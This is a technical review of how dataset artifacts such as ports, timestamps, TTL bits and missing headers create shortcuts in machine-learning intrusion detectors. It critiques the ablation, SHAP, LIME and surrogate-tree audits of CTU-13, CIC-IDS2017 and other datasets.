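An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supports step 3. A standard network was 76.68% accurate. When researchers blanked a random 90% of the pixels in the test images only, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they also blanked 90% of the pixels in the training images and retrained the network, accuracy was 63.53%. So most of the first drop came from testing the network on images unlike those used in training, and only about 13 points came from lost information.

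They also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

In ROAR tests on photographs, integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. This matters for detectors because Warnecke and colleagues, who recommend integrated gradients for security, measured descriptive accuracy by deleting features without retraining. But ROAR is itself biased towards rankings that remove solid patches. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the attributions before ranking the pixels. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in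 76 of 81 comparisons. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained network was 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels were blanked, but only 28% accurate after one random block of the same area was blanked. Integrated gradients may therefore have scored poorly partly because its top pixels are scattered. Flow records and app features have no spatial layout, so neither result is much evidence of how integrated gradients performs on them.

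An auditor looking for shortcuts should also remove the same features from every record. ROAR instead removes different inputs from each image, based on attributions for the class that the network predicted. The pattern of removed inputs can then reveal the class, and a retrained model could learn from it.

### Unused code in authorship attribution

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* gives a good example of the gap between masking and retraining. In its authorship experiment, deleting unused template code lowered accuracy by 48% without retraining, but by only 6% and 7% for the two attribution methods after retraining. The 1,632 C++ files came from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming contest, and covered the same eight problems solved by each of 204 people. Because everyone solved the same problems, a classifier can't recognise authors by the task they chose, but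 it can still recognise the templates that contestants reuse to save time.

Deleting unused code from only the test files is a fairly realistic form of masking. The researchers edited the source files and then recomputed the features, so every feature that depended on the template changed together, and a programmer could have written the edited files. The 48% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how badly the original systems would do on authors who don't paste templates. Someone who ran only the retraining test would have concluded that the templates hardly mattered and missed that the published systems depended on them.

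Deleting the template at its source also avoided the problem of redundant features. If the researchers had dropped individual features instead, the retrained systems could still have recognised the template from the remaining ones.

### Removing groups in stages

An auditor of network data often can't go back to the source and has to guess which columns belong together. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) shows how much can depend on that guess. Atif and Ali trained XGBoost, a program for boosted decision trees, on the UNSW-NB15 dataset. They tested it on held-out data from UNSW-NB15 and on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which a different institution had collected on another network.

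After discarding the port numbers, Atif and Ali tested each of the 38 remaining features with a one-split decision tree. They treated any feature with an F1 above 0.90 as a suspected shortcut. These features fell into three groups: time-to-live (TTL), a counter in each packet whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system; packet lengths; and TCP flags and window sizes. They removed the groups cumulatively and retrained after each removal.

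| Features removed | Features left | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.9972 | 0.0488 |
| TTL, packet lengths | 32 | 0.9972 | 0.0282 |
| TTL, packet lengths, TCP flags and windows | 29 | 0.9966 | 0.8116 |

On the original dataset, removing seven more features after TTL lowered performance by only 0.0006, too little to suggest that any of them mattered. But on the other network, removing the last three of the seven raised the share of attacks detected from 1.5% to 87%. Atif and Ali conclude that the misleading signal was spread over many features, so removing only some of them left enough to mislead the model.

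That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. They did not try removing only the TCP features, which might have worked just as well. They also chose the final feature set by its score on the second dataset, so 0.81 is probably optimistic. A detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.67 on this balanced test. Theirs raised false alarms on 27% of benign traffic. With the same 29 features, a model trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15 had an F1 of only 0.07. The result is good evidence that a loss measured on the original dataset can miss features that matter on other datasets, but weak evidence that these 29 features are free of artifacts.

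### One port number against ten datasets

*Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest single-feature test in intrusion detection, which examined the destination port. This number identifies the service a connection is addressed to, such as 80 for unencrypted web traffic or 22 for remote logins. Researchers usually discard IP addresses before training but often keep the destination port. The paper lists 29 published detectors that kept at least one metadata feature. Automatic feature-selection methods will pick a good shortcut, and in some cases they had picked the port or its equivalent as one of the best features.

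For each of ten well-known datasets, D'hooge and colleagues deleted every column except the label and the destination port (or the service name in NSL-KDD, which has no port), and merged all attack types into one class. They then discarded records from the larger class until the two classes were equal in size, so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. They trained a random forest of ten trees on 80% of the remaining records, tested it on the other 20% and separately on the discarded records, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. Results were only slightly worse when they trained on 20% and tested on 80%.

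The choice of model matters because port numbers are labels, and their numeric order may not separate attacks from benign traffic. For example, attacks may use ports 21, 22 and 8080 while benign traffic uses 53, 80 and 443. A tree with several levels can separate these two groups, but a linear model with one weight for the port number can't, and neither can the one-split trees that Atif and Ali used.

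| Dataset | Accuracy on the whole dataset | Lowest subset | Highest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% | 94.5% | 99.6% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% | 55.2% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% | – | – |
| NSL-KDD | 75.4% | – | – |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% | – | – |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% | 70.7% | 89.7% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% | 71.1% | 99.2% |
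| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% | 57.9% | 100% |

The paper's main claim is that the port alone gives 70 to 100% accuracy. Most of the results fall in that range, but accuracy was only 66.3% on ISCX-IDS2012 as a whole, and 67.9% and 57.9% on two of its subsets, both floods of traffic aimed at web servers. It was 55.2% and 63.7% on the two infiltration subsets of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. In all these cases the attacks used the same ports as the simulated benign users. Accuracy was highest where attacks were spread over many ports, as in port scans, while the simulated users kept to a few services.

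The NSL-KDD figure is for the dataset's own training and test sets, where the test set includes attacks that are not in the training set. When D'hooge and colleagues mixed the records and split them at random, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 90.0%. They concede that splitting the other datasets by time would also have removed some of the effect.

The port-only model's balanced accuracy of 90% shows that a model given the port can easily use it to reduce its training error, and that some of a published score may come from it. Masking or attribution can test whether a particular detector relies on the port. The port alone is not a usable detector, because it would raise too many false alarms. On CIC-IDS2017, the port-only model misclassified 15.4% of the leftover benign records, which would be an intolerable rate.

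Other metadata did about as well. Source addresses often separated the classes perfectly, because the same machines attacked throughout. Timestamps alone gave about 70% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and at least 85% on the other datasets that had them. Even the source port gave between 60% and over 90%, although the sender's operating system normally assigns it more or less arbitrarily. D'hooge and colleagues point out that different operating systems assign ports from different ranges. If the attackers all run Linux and the victims all run Windows, the source port partly reveals which machines are the attackers.

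### Does a port carry real information?

Many engineers keep the destination port because they consider it legitimate evidence. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) calls port targeting "a basic fingerprint of many attack types", since password-guessing attacks concentrate on ports 22, 3389 and 445 and web attacks on 80 and 443. The paper ranks the port third in importance on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with a score of 0.18. This is one of the datasets on which the port alone reached about 90%, so a feature with a modest importance score can still be a strong predictor. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment* (2026) instead keeps the port as context that helps a model tell abnormal volumes on a service from ordinary ones.

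D'hooge and colleagues accept that the argument has some merit in theory, but they reply that the makers of these datasets did nothing to balance the ports. They argue that the port becomes a shortcut unless attacks and benign traffic are equally common on every port, in which case it is useless and might as well be left out.

The first half of the dilemma is too strong. If attacks make up half the traffic on both the remote-login port and the web port, the port alone does not help to predict an attack. But it can still help a model interpret the connection rate, because fifty connections a minute may be normal for a web server and a clear sign of password guessing on a login service. A model could learn this from a balanced dataset without also learning to treat some ports as signs of an attack. The second half of the dilemma is right about the datasets tested, where the mix of ports reflects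 which attacks and user activities the datasets' makers chose to simulate.

Port scans are the strongest case for keeping port information, because a scan consists of contacting many ports. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) trained a model on only the source and destination ports from the Kitsune dataset. The model separated scans from everything else with a Macro-F1 of 0.9997, but the same two features gave only 0.39 for telling all the attack categories apart. However, a single record contains one destination port, so a model of single records can only learn which port numbers the scans in this dataset touched. The number of distinct ports a machine has contacted describes the behaviour directly. Where that count was available, it was among the features that contributed most to the SHAP explanations of detected scans. Such counts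 also carry a risk, because software computes them by grouping records by address.

Replacing port numbers with broad categories does not stop detectors from using ports as a shortcut. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) sorted ports into four categories, including one for packets with no port. They trained four small models on one industrial dataset, where F1 was about 0.97. F1 fell to between 0.09 and 0.28 on two other networks with their natural mix of traffic. SHAP scores ranked "no destination port" as the decision tree's most important feature. That category covered 40.5% of attack traffic in the training dataset but only 0.42% and 0.09% in the other two. However, eight of the 16 features were port categories, so the models had little else to learn from, and one of the two target datasets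 also lacked the TCP flags used in training. The study shows that the port categories failed to transfer, but it does not show how well a model without them would have done.

Anyone who keeps the port as a feature in a detector meant to work on other networks should have to justify it. They can do so by training the detector with and without the port and comparing the two versions on traffic from a network that contributed no training data.

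### Four feature sets on one collection

Roy and Minu tested the removal of groups of features on traffic records from the CyberFlowIoT-GICAP collection. They trained four types of model on four sets of features, with three random splits by capture file for each combination, for a total of 48 runs. The table gives the mean Macro-F1 and its standard deviation in percent. The first feature set leaves out the timestamps.

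| Model | All 75 features | Without host identifiers (69) | Behaviour only (55) | Behaviour and timestamps (61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
| Linear classifier | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 89.33 ± 6.45 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

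Roy and Minu conclude that removing ports and protocol fields in addition to the host identifiers makes detectors generalise better, since LightGBM rose from 88.36% to 92.58%. With three runs, the standard errors of the two means are about 3.7 and 4.7 points, so the 4.2-point gain could easily be chance if the runs were independent.

All four models improved, but they shared the same splits, so their results are not independent and give much weaker support than four separate experiments would. Three very different models have the same standard deviation of 8.18 on the behavioural features, so nearly all the variation must come from which captures landed in the test set. If all four feature sets were tested on the same three splits, the fair comparison is within each split. A gain of about four points in every split would be convincing, unlike a gain of 13 in one and none in the others. Roy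 and Minu report only means and standard deviations, so the gain in each split is unknown.

The evidence on timestamps is stronger, but it comes from recall on one attack rather than from the overall scores. In ARP spoofing, an attacker secretly relays other devices' traffic. LightGBM detected 35.66% of these attacks using only behavioural features and 99.50% when timestamps were added. The gain of 64 percentage points is far larger than the standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.37. A decision tree needs only two splits on the timestamp to isolate the period when this attack was recorded. A linear classifier can only raise or lower its score steadily over time, and its recall stayed at 35.48%.

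The neural network did worse overall with timestamps, mainly because its recall on denial-of-service attacks fell from 99.89% to 72.52%. The standard deviation of the lower figure is 47.57, which is consistent with two runs catching nearly every attack and a third catching fewer than a fifth. One bad run would not show that neural networks resist this shortcut, and the same network's recall on ARP spoofing rose from 35.52% to 65.72% with timestamps.

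Removing features had its most striking effect on DNS beaconing, in which infected devices send an attacker short, regular messages disguised as ordinary address lookups. With all 75 features, the three non-linear models each caught 27.78% of these attacks, but with only the behavioural features, no model caught any. Macro-F1 could not have shown this loss, because beaconing accounts for only 1,611 of the 741,907 attack records, or 0.2%. An auditor therefore needs recall for each attack type as well as an overall score.

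Roy and Minu say that the models had memorised the attacker's IP address. That is likely, but moving from 75 features to 55 also removed the ports and 12 application and protocol fields, and they report beaconing recall for the non-linear models only with 75 and 55 features. The 27.78% is also uncertain. Three models have the same mean and the same standard deviation of 4.81, and recalls of 25%, 25% and 33.3% would produce both figures. Such simple fractions suggest that the test sets contained very few beaconing records, or a few clusters of identical ones. A recall of zero doesn't prove that behaviour contains no information about beaconing. With so few examples, a model may rate these records as more suspicious than average without any of them reaching the alarm threshold. Reporting beaconing recall for the 69-feature models at several alarm thresholds would show how much of the loss was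 due to the addresses.

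## Deciding whether a highly ranked feature is an artifact

Attribution and ablation don't show whether a detector should use a feature. To decide that, an auditor has to find out why the feature separates the classes, usually by checking how people collected the data.

### Four questions for each top feature

1. *Does the attack's mechanism explain it?* Guessing a password takes many login attempts, so a high connection rate follows from the attack. No attack has to happen on a Tuesday.
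2. *How are its values distributed in each class?* The auditor compares how often a value occurs among attacks and among benign records, then repeats this for each attack type and recording session. A difference that comes from a single session is suspicious.
3. *How did the collection produce that pattern?* The cause might be the choice of machines, the recording schedule, the labelling rule or later processing.
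4. *Would the pattern hold on another network, or in another month?* This is a prediction, and the auditor should test it if a second dataset exists.

The third question matters most. An auditor should call a feature an artifact when it differs between the classes because of how the data was collected rather than how the attack works. The answer to the fourth question isn't enough on its own, because legitimate signals also stop working when attackers change their tools, and an artifact can keep working on a second dataset if both laboratories used the same kind of machines.

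Nadeem and colleagues use a broader category that also includes features whose distribution in the data doesn't represent real conditions. Separating these features from artifacts matters because the remedies differ. Engineers should normally remove an artifact, but more representative data may be enough when a real signal occurs at the wrong frequency.

### The botnet detector and its data

Nadeem and colleagues' review includes a complete audit of a detector for botnets, which are groups of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. They used CTU-13, a set of 13 recordings made at the Czech Technical University in 2011 (Stratosphere Laboratory, *The CTU-13 Dataset*). In each recording, the makers ran malware on virtual machines attached to the university's network. The dataset is old but still widely used. Stratosphere Laboratory's *Real attack traffic. Labelled. And free* calls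 it the benchmark for new detection methods.

The data consist of 64,855,215 benign and 1,535,374 malicious flow records, so 2.3% are malicious. Each record has 12 features: start time, duration, protocol, source port, destination port, direction, connection state, two type-of-service fields, total packets, total bytes and bytes sent by the source. Of the benign flows, the dataset's makers marked only 3.2 million as normal, using filters for computers they knew. The other 61.7 million are background traffic from the rest of the university, which nobody verified as benign.

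Nadeem and colleagues trained two models: a gradient boosting machine, which is an ensemble where each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and a single decision tree with nine nodes. The ensemble reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, and the single tree reached 83.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of malicious and benign flows that a model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The single tree learned from the labels rather than the ensemble's outputs, so it is not a surrogate for the ensemble. If both models rely most on the same features, the data probably contain a shortcut that both use, but the ensemble doesn't necessarily follow the single tree's rules.

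They then explained 140 flows from the test set: 50 malicious and 50 benign flows that the larger model classified correctly, 20 false alarms and 20 missed attacks. This is a sensible sample for studying errors, but a ranking averaged over it doesn't represent ordinary traffic. The sample also covers the 13 recordings poorly. One has only 293 malicious flows, so a random draw of 70 malicious flows would almost always miss it.

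SHAP ranked destination port, source port and start time highest. Nadeem and colleagues also print the rules of the small decision tree. Of its nine tests, three use the destination port, two use the start time, two use the connection state, one uses the source port and one uses the direction. None uses duration, packets or bytes, which most directly describe how a connection behaved.

### Start time and source port

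In the first and ninth recordings, both from August 2011, time predicts the label because the makers decided when to start the malware, not because of anything about the botnet. The notes in *CTU Malware Capture Botnet 42*, on the first recording, describe an hour of background traffic alone, after which the makers ran the malware until five minutes before the end. *CTU-Malware-Capture-Botnet-50* contains a timeline of the ninth. The makers began recording at 12:01, ran ten clean machines for about two hours, then infected the first at 14:24 and the last at 15:04.

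To show that the larger model used start time, Nadeem and colleagues moved the start time of one benign flow back four weeks. The model had rated the flow 65% likely to be malicious, but after the change rated it 94% likely to be benign. Start time had a large effect on this decision, but one flow isn't enough to tell how often that happens. The first recording dates from 10 August 2011, so the altered start time is probably earlier than any in the training data.

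Shifting the start time of every test flow and counting the changed labels would be more informative. The shift should go forwards as well as backwards, because a deployed detector only sees later dates. The small tree splits start times on 13 and 15 August 2011. Every connection made since then falls on the later side of both splits, so neither split would separate one live connection from another.

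Source ports have a similar problem, since their range depends on the sender's operating system. In *ENCODE*, Cao, Blaise and colleagues (2022) plotted the source ports for each class in CTU-13 and found that a large share of malicious flows used ports below 6000, most often 2077, 1025 and 2079. They traced this pattern to the infected machines, which all ran Windows XP. By default, XP picks source ports from 1025 to 5000, so a model that uses the source port is partly recognising the dataset makers' virtual machines. Later versions of Windows pick ports from 49152 upwards, so the pattern would probably fail on a network of newer computers. Cao's and Nadeem's papers share two authors, so they aren't independent, but anyone with the dataset can repeat the plot.

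Some researchers still give detectors port numbers from CTU-13. *Botnet Detection on CTU-13 Using Lightweight Machine Learning Models* (2026) sorts ports into three ranges and also keeps the raw numbers when they are informative. The ranges wouldn't remove the artifact if they were applied to source ports, because Windows XP's default source ports all fall in the middle range, from 1024 to 49151, and those of later Windows versions fall in the top one.

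### Why a lower score can be an improvement

When Nadeem and colleagues retrained without start time and source port, balanced accuracy fell to 74.4% for the larger model and 58.1% for the small tree. They call this an improvement because the original scores came partly from recognising when the dataset's makers ran the malware and on which machines, which is no help on any other network.

The lower figures are more realistic estimates, but whether the retrained detector is also better was not tested. That would have required running both versions on traffic collected elsewhere. *CESNET-CC25* (2025), a newer collection of flow records, could be used for this, but it covers only communication between bots and their controllers, whereas some of the CTU-13 bots also sent spam and generated fake clicks on advertisements.

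The ablation removed the two features together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the 12-point loss. It also kept the destination port. In the test by D'hooge and colleagues, the port alone gave 70.6% accuracy on balanced CTU-13 records, so much of the remaining 74.4% could come from it.

Even behavioural features may be artifacts. The dataset's makers limited the infected machine's outgoing traffic to 20 kilobits per second in the first recording and, according to *CTU Malware Capture Botnet 49*, to 100 kilobits per second in the eighth. Sending 100 kilobytes takes 40 seconds at 20 kilobits per second, but 0.08 seconds at 10 megabits per second. Long durations could therefore result from the speed limit rather than the malware. This is only a suspicion, but an auditor who looked only at features with suspicious names would never check it.

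The retrained scores also weaken one of Nadeem and colleagues' arguments. They recommend models that people can read directly, and describe the small tree as only slightly worse than the larger model. The gap between the two grew from 2.8 points with the artifacts to 16.3 without them. Some of the larger gap may be due to the tree's size, since a larger tree could combine more of the remaining features. Still, a shortcut can make a simple model look nearly as good as a complex one, because a few splits are enough to exploit it.

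### Two errors that need the training data beside them

Nadeem and colleagues picked one false alarm at random. SHAP gave the highest score to the connection state, which had the value 54, and the second highest to the source having sent 186 bytes. Neither value explains the alarm by itself. The connection state summarises which control signals each side sent, and 54 is the software's code for one combination. In the training data, however, both values occurred almost exclusively in malicious flows, so the alarm had some basis.

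That explains the error but doesn't show whether state 54 is an artifact. The auditor would next decode the value and count how many of the 13 recordings it appears in. If one malware program sent the same short request thousands of times, the combination of state 54 and 186 bytes might be a signature of that program. It would then be evidence of that infection but would help little in finding other infections.

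The second case was a missed attack on destination port 3389, the port for remote desktop connections. The port's SHAP score had a magnitude of 0.539, and no other feature's exceeded 0.05. The port pushed the model towards a benign verdict, even though attackers often target remote desktop servers. Nadeem and colleagues found that mostly benign hosts used remote desktop in CTU-13, and concluded that the model had learned to treat the port as a sign of normal traffic.

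This is probably right, but "mostly benign" is weak evidence in a dataset where 97.7% of all flows are benign. If port 3389 appeared in 1% of each class, about 649,000 benign flows and 15,000 malicious ones would use it, so 97.7% of its flows would be benign even though the port carried no information. The auditor needs the rate within each class, which Nadeem and colleagues don't give. State 54 doesn't have this problem. Only 2.3% of flows are malicious, so a value that is almost exclusively malicious must be far more common among malicious flows than among benign ones.

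The label of the missed flow is also worth checking. Its timestamp seems to fall in the eighth recording, where the makers labelled all traffic to or from the infected address as botnet traffic. They warn that flows from unknown computers to that machine are not necessarily malicious. In their timeline for the ninth recording, later the same day, they mention many remote desktop attacks from outside that were unrelated to their bots. So the missed flow may have been a stranger's attempt to log in to the infected machine. Other university computers were probably receiving similar attempts, and the model would have learned to treat those as benign because they were labelled as background.

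Auditors should also check which class the scores in such tables refer to. The paper lists positive scores for both state 54 and port 3389, although it reports that they pushed the model's output in opposite directions.

### When SHAP and LIME disagree

Nadeem and colleagues report a 25.5% disagreement rate between SHAP's top three features and LIME's across the 140 flows. They took the metric from earlier work by Krishna and colleagues and don't give the formula. If it is the share of each list that is missing from the other, the lists had a little over two features in common on average.

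The average hides some large differences. These are the sizes of the main scores for the false alarm, ignoring their signs:

| Feature | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Connection state | 0.234 | 0.01 |
| Bytes sent by the source | 0.176 | 0.00 |
| Start time | 0.121 | 0.14 |
| Destination port | 0.112 | 0.12 |
| Source port | 0.111 | 0.17 |

LIME ranked the two artifacts first and second, whereas SHAP ranked them third and fifth. Start time is the only feature in both top threes. The artifacts' SHAP scores have the same sign and add up to 0.232, almost as much as the score for connection state, so grouping the two features would have made the problem easier to see.

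Two methods can rank features differently because they compare the input with different alternatives. At this stage the rankings are only used to choose which features to investigate, so the auditor should check every feature that either method ranks highly, rather than average the rankings or pick the one that looks more sensible. Missing an artifact is worse than checking a feature that turns out to be legitimate.

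If SHAP and LIME disagree about a particular decision, the auditor can test the detector directly. For the false alarm, the auditor would replace state 54 with other states plausible for a connection of eight packets and record how the output changes. A large change would support SHAP's score. The auditor should also check whether the disagreement is larger than LIME's variation between runs. Nadeem and colleagues found that LIME gave very low weights to all features for almost all the flows, which they interpreted as low confidence rather than evidence that the features were unimportant.

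Small differences near the cut-off don't need this much work. For the missed attack, SHAP ranked source port third and start time fourth, but their scores (0.0488 and 0.0475) were so close that which one made the top three was nearly a matter of chance.

### Features whose meaning depends on the network

Destination port is partly a real signal of the attack and partly an artifact of how the data was collected. The bot in the first recording sent spam, which has to go to mail servers, and these normally accept mail on port 25. The small tree first tests whether the destination port is 52 or lower, which would separate mail from web traffic. The pattern also depends on the collection, because the dataset's makers chose which malware to run and the university's users determined which ports looked benign.

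The signal's value also varies between networks. In an office where all outgoing mail passes through one server, a desktop computer that contacts port 25 on any other machine is very suspicious, but such connections are routine at a company that hosts mail servers. Similarly, remote desktop (port 3389) may be ordinary on a university network and forbidden in a bank.

The auditor can report the condition under which such a feature works, since calling it an artifact would discard real evidence and calling it legitimate would hide that the detector may fail elsewhere. For port 3389, the report could state that the model treats remote desktop as a sign of benign traffic and that this reflects one university network in 2011. It could also state that the port's score fell from 0.539 to 0.154 after retraining without start time and source port, but remained the highest for that flow. The report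 should also give the detector's performance with and without the destination port, which Nadeem and colleagues did not measure, and name the networks where the assumption about remote desktop is likely to be wrong.

The people who run the detector can then decide, because they know what their own network allows. If they plan to use it on a single network, they can check the condition against a few weeks of their own traffic. A vendor that sells one detector to many customers can't check every customer's traffic, so it should keep the port only if that improves detection on outside networks.

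## Audits of published network traffic detectors

In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) audited models that other researchers had published with near-perfect scores, whereas the auditors of CTU-13 trained the models they explained. Jacobs and colleagues chose papers with public code and data, reproduced the results, and looked for shortcuts with Trustee, their tool for imitating a detector with a decision tree small enough to read.

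### How Trustee builds a surrogate tree

Trustee needs a detector it can query and a dataset, preferably the one used for training. It works as follows, with the starting values that Jacobs and colleagues suggest:

1. Run the detector on every record and replace the true labels with its outputs.
2. Draw a random 30% of the records and train a decision tree on part of them.
3. Test the tree on the rest of the sample. Add the records where it disagrees with the detector back to the pool, so that later trees see them more often.
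4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune that tree to its top ten branches, meaning those that classify the most records.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times and keep the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Fidelity measures how closely the tree reproduces the detector's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. For a classifier, it is an F1 score with the detector's outputs in place of the true labels. For a detector that returns a number, it is R², the share of the variation in the detector's scores that the tree reproduces. Step 6 is included because the trees vary from run to run. In 50 runs without this step on one detector, most trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80% of records.

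The auditor reads the final tree and looks for rules that make no sense as signs of an attack. The auditor then repeatedly removes the leading feature, retrains the detector, and builds a new tree to see what has taken that feature's place.

An attribution score gives a feature's contribution to one decision, while a surrogate tree gives rules with thresholds, such as "destination port at most 21.5", and shows how many records follow each rule. The tree also needs no background data. However, it only imitates the detector, so if two features always change together, the tree may use one while the detector uses the other.

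The tree reveals less about a detector when the detector is more accurate. Suppose a detector and an ordinary decision tree trained on the true labels are each right on 99% of records. The ordinary tree would then match the detector on at least 98% of records, without querying it. Jacobs and colleagues compared trees selected for fidelity with trees selected for accuracy on the true labels and found no significant difference, which they attribute to the detectors' excellent accuracy. A high-fidelity tree is therefore good evidence that the dataset contains an easy way to separate the classes, but weaker evidence that the detector uses it. Wang and colleagues criticise Trustee for depending too much on the specific classifier, but when detectors are near-perfect, the bigger worry seems to be that its trees depend too little on the classifier.

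### VPN traffic and missing Ethernet headers

One of the audited models is a neural network that separates VPN traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee produced a decision tree with only three splits, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, and the tree matched the neural network's output on every test case.

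None of these bytes has anything to do with VPNs. Each session begins with 40 bytes of metadata from the capture file. An Ethernet header comes next in the non-VPN recordings, but about 90% of the VPN recordings go straight to the IP header. Byte 49 is therefore the IP protocol number in most VPN sessions, either 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP. In the other sessions it is the fourth byte of the sender's hardware address. The tree first tests whether byte 49 is at most 17, which works because most of the machines that made the non-VPN recordings happened to have a larger number in that part of their address. Two had a smaller number, and the tree uses byte 43 to separate their sessions from the VPN sessions.

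Jacobs and colleagues then altered bytes in the test sessions without retraining the network.

| Bytes altered | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes so that the tree would misclassify every VPN session did not change the network's scores. The tree had perfect fidelity, but it did not describe how the network decides. A missing Ethernet header moves every later field forward by 14 bytes, so the same artifact appears in dozens of places, and the network could evidently classify sessions without these three bytes.

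The two example sessions that Jacobs and colleagues print contain an even simpler giveaway. Byte 23 of a capture file records the link type, which is 1 in the session with an Ethernet header and 101 in the one without. Altering bytes 32 to 63 does not change this byte, which may partly explain why F1 was still 0.856.

Jacobs and colleagues compare the result in the last row to a coin flip. The fall to 0.398 probably overstates how much of the network's performance came from the headers, since a session with 128 altered bytes is unlike anything in the training data. A cleaner test would be to retrain the network after stripping the capture metadata and Ethernet headers from every session, so that the same fields occupy the same byte positions in both classes. The case for a shortcut holds even if the drop is overstated, because the missing headers explain why the tree's rules worked.

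### Heartbleed in CIC-IDS2017

The CIC-IDS2017 dataset contains benign traffic and 13 kinds of attack, described by 78 flow features. Several papers report average precision and recall above 99% on it, and Jacobs and colleagues got similar results with a random forest. They looked closely at Heartbleed, an attack on a bug in encryption software. The attacker sends a short message whose size field overstates its length. A vulnerable server pads its reply to the false size with whatever is in its memory, which can include passwords.

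The full surrogate tree had 899 nodes and 450 branches, too many to read usefully. In the tree pruned to three branches, the first split separated every Heartbleed record by checking whether the longest packet the server sent exceeded about 12,000 bytes. Later splits used destination ports 21 and 22 to identify password guessing against file-transfer and remote-login services. When Jacobs and colleagues removed the packet-length feature, the total time between the server's packets separated Heartbleed almost as well.

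Jacobs and colleagues attribute the high values of both features to the attackers never closing the connection between malicious messages in the original recordings. A large reply is at least partly a real signal because it follows from how Heartbleed works, but a connection that stays open for a long time reflects how the dataset's makers chose to run the attack.

The forest missed all 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks generated to test it. The attacks came from the same tool and had the same packet sizes, but they closed the connection once the server had leaked data.

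This result also counts against the surrogate tree. The longest packet was about as long as before, so the tree's first rule should have caught the new attacks. The forest presumably relied on features that changed when the connection became shorter. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, and each tree can use only a random selection of features at each split, so the forest is likely to rely on several features even when one would be enough. SHAP scores for the missed attacks could have shown which features led the forest to miss them despite their packet length.

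Some of the failure may come from too few training examples. The test set was a quarter of the data and held as few as three Heartbleed records, which implies about nine for training. Jacobs and colleagues balanced the classes by random oversampling, which repeats existing records and adds no variety. A classifier that has seen nine near-identical examples of an attack may miss a variant even if nothing about the recording was unusual.

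### nPrint and time-to-live bits

nPrint turns the first five packets of a connection into 4,480 features, one for each header bit. A feature is 0 or 1 if the bit exists and −1 if it does not. A model trained automatically on these features reached an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017.

The surrogate tree separated benign traffic from attacks mainly by bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field, a number that each router lowers by one when it forwards a packet. Most attacks came from a Linux machine, which sets the initial TTL to 64, and the flooding attacks came from a Windows machine, which sets it to 128. All the attackers were outside the monitored network, while the benign users were inside.

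One or two bits of the TTL are enough because of how its values are written in binary. A packet that has not yet passed a router has a TTL of 64 (01000000) or 128 (10000000). After one router, these become 63 (00111111) and 127 (01111111). The third bit changes from 0 to 1 in both cases, so it shows whether the packet came from outside. Among the outside packets, the second bit separates Windows from Linux. The model could therefore recognise an attack by where the attacker's computer was and which operating system it ran.

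Jacobs and colleagues set the TTL bits to −1 in every record and retrained the model, then repeated this with the next most prominent features until only the TCP options remained. These optional settings in the TCP header also vary with the operating system. The model still reached an F1 of 0.990.

They then tested the original model on 12 hours of traffic from a university campus. Suricata, a rule-based intrusion detection system, supplied the labels.

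| Class | Flows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| Average | – | 0.256 | 0.315 | 0.282 |

The average is poor, but artifacts are only one possible cause. The campus attacks differed from those in CIC-IDS2017, and "benign" here means only that Suricata raised no alert.

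In the data that nPrint's makers had prepared, most port scans consisted of a single packet, so all the features of the second packet were −1. The surrogate tree used those values to recognise scans. The original CIC-IDS2017 recordings don't have this pattern, so it is an artifact of later processing. On the campus network, most scans included a second packet that cancelled the connection, and the model missed 86% of them.

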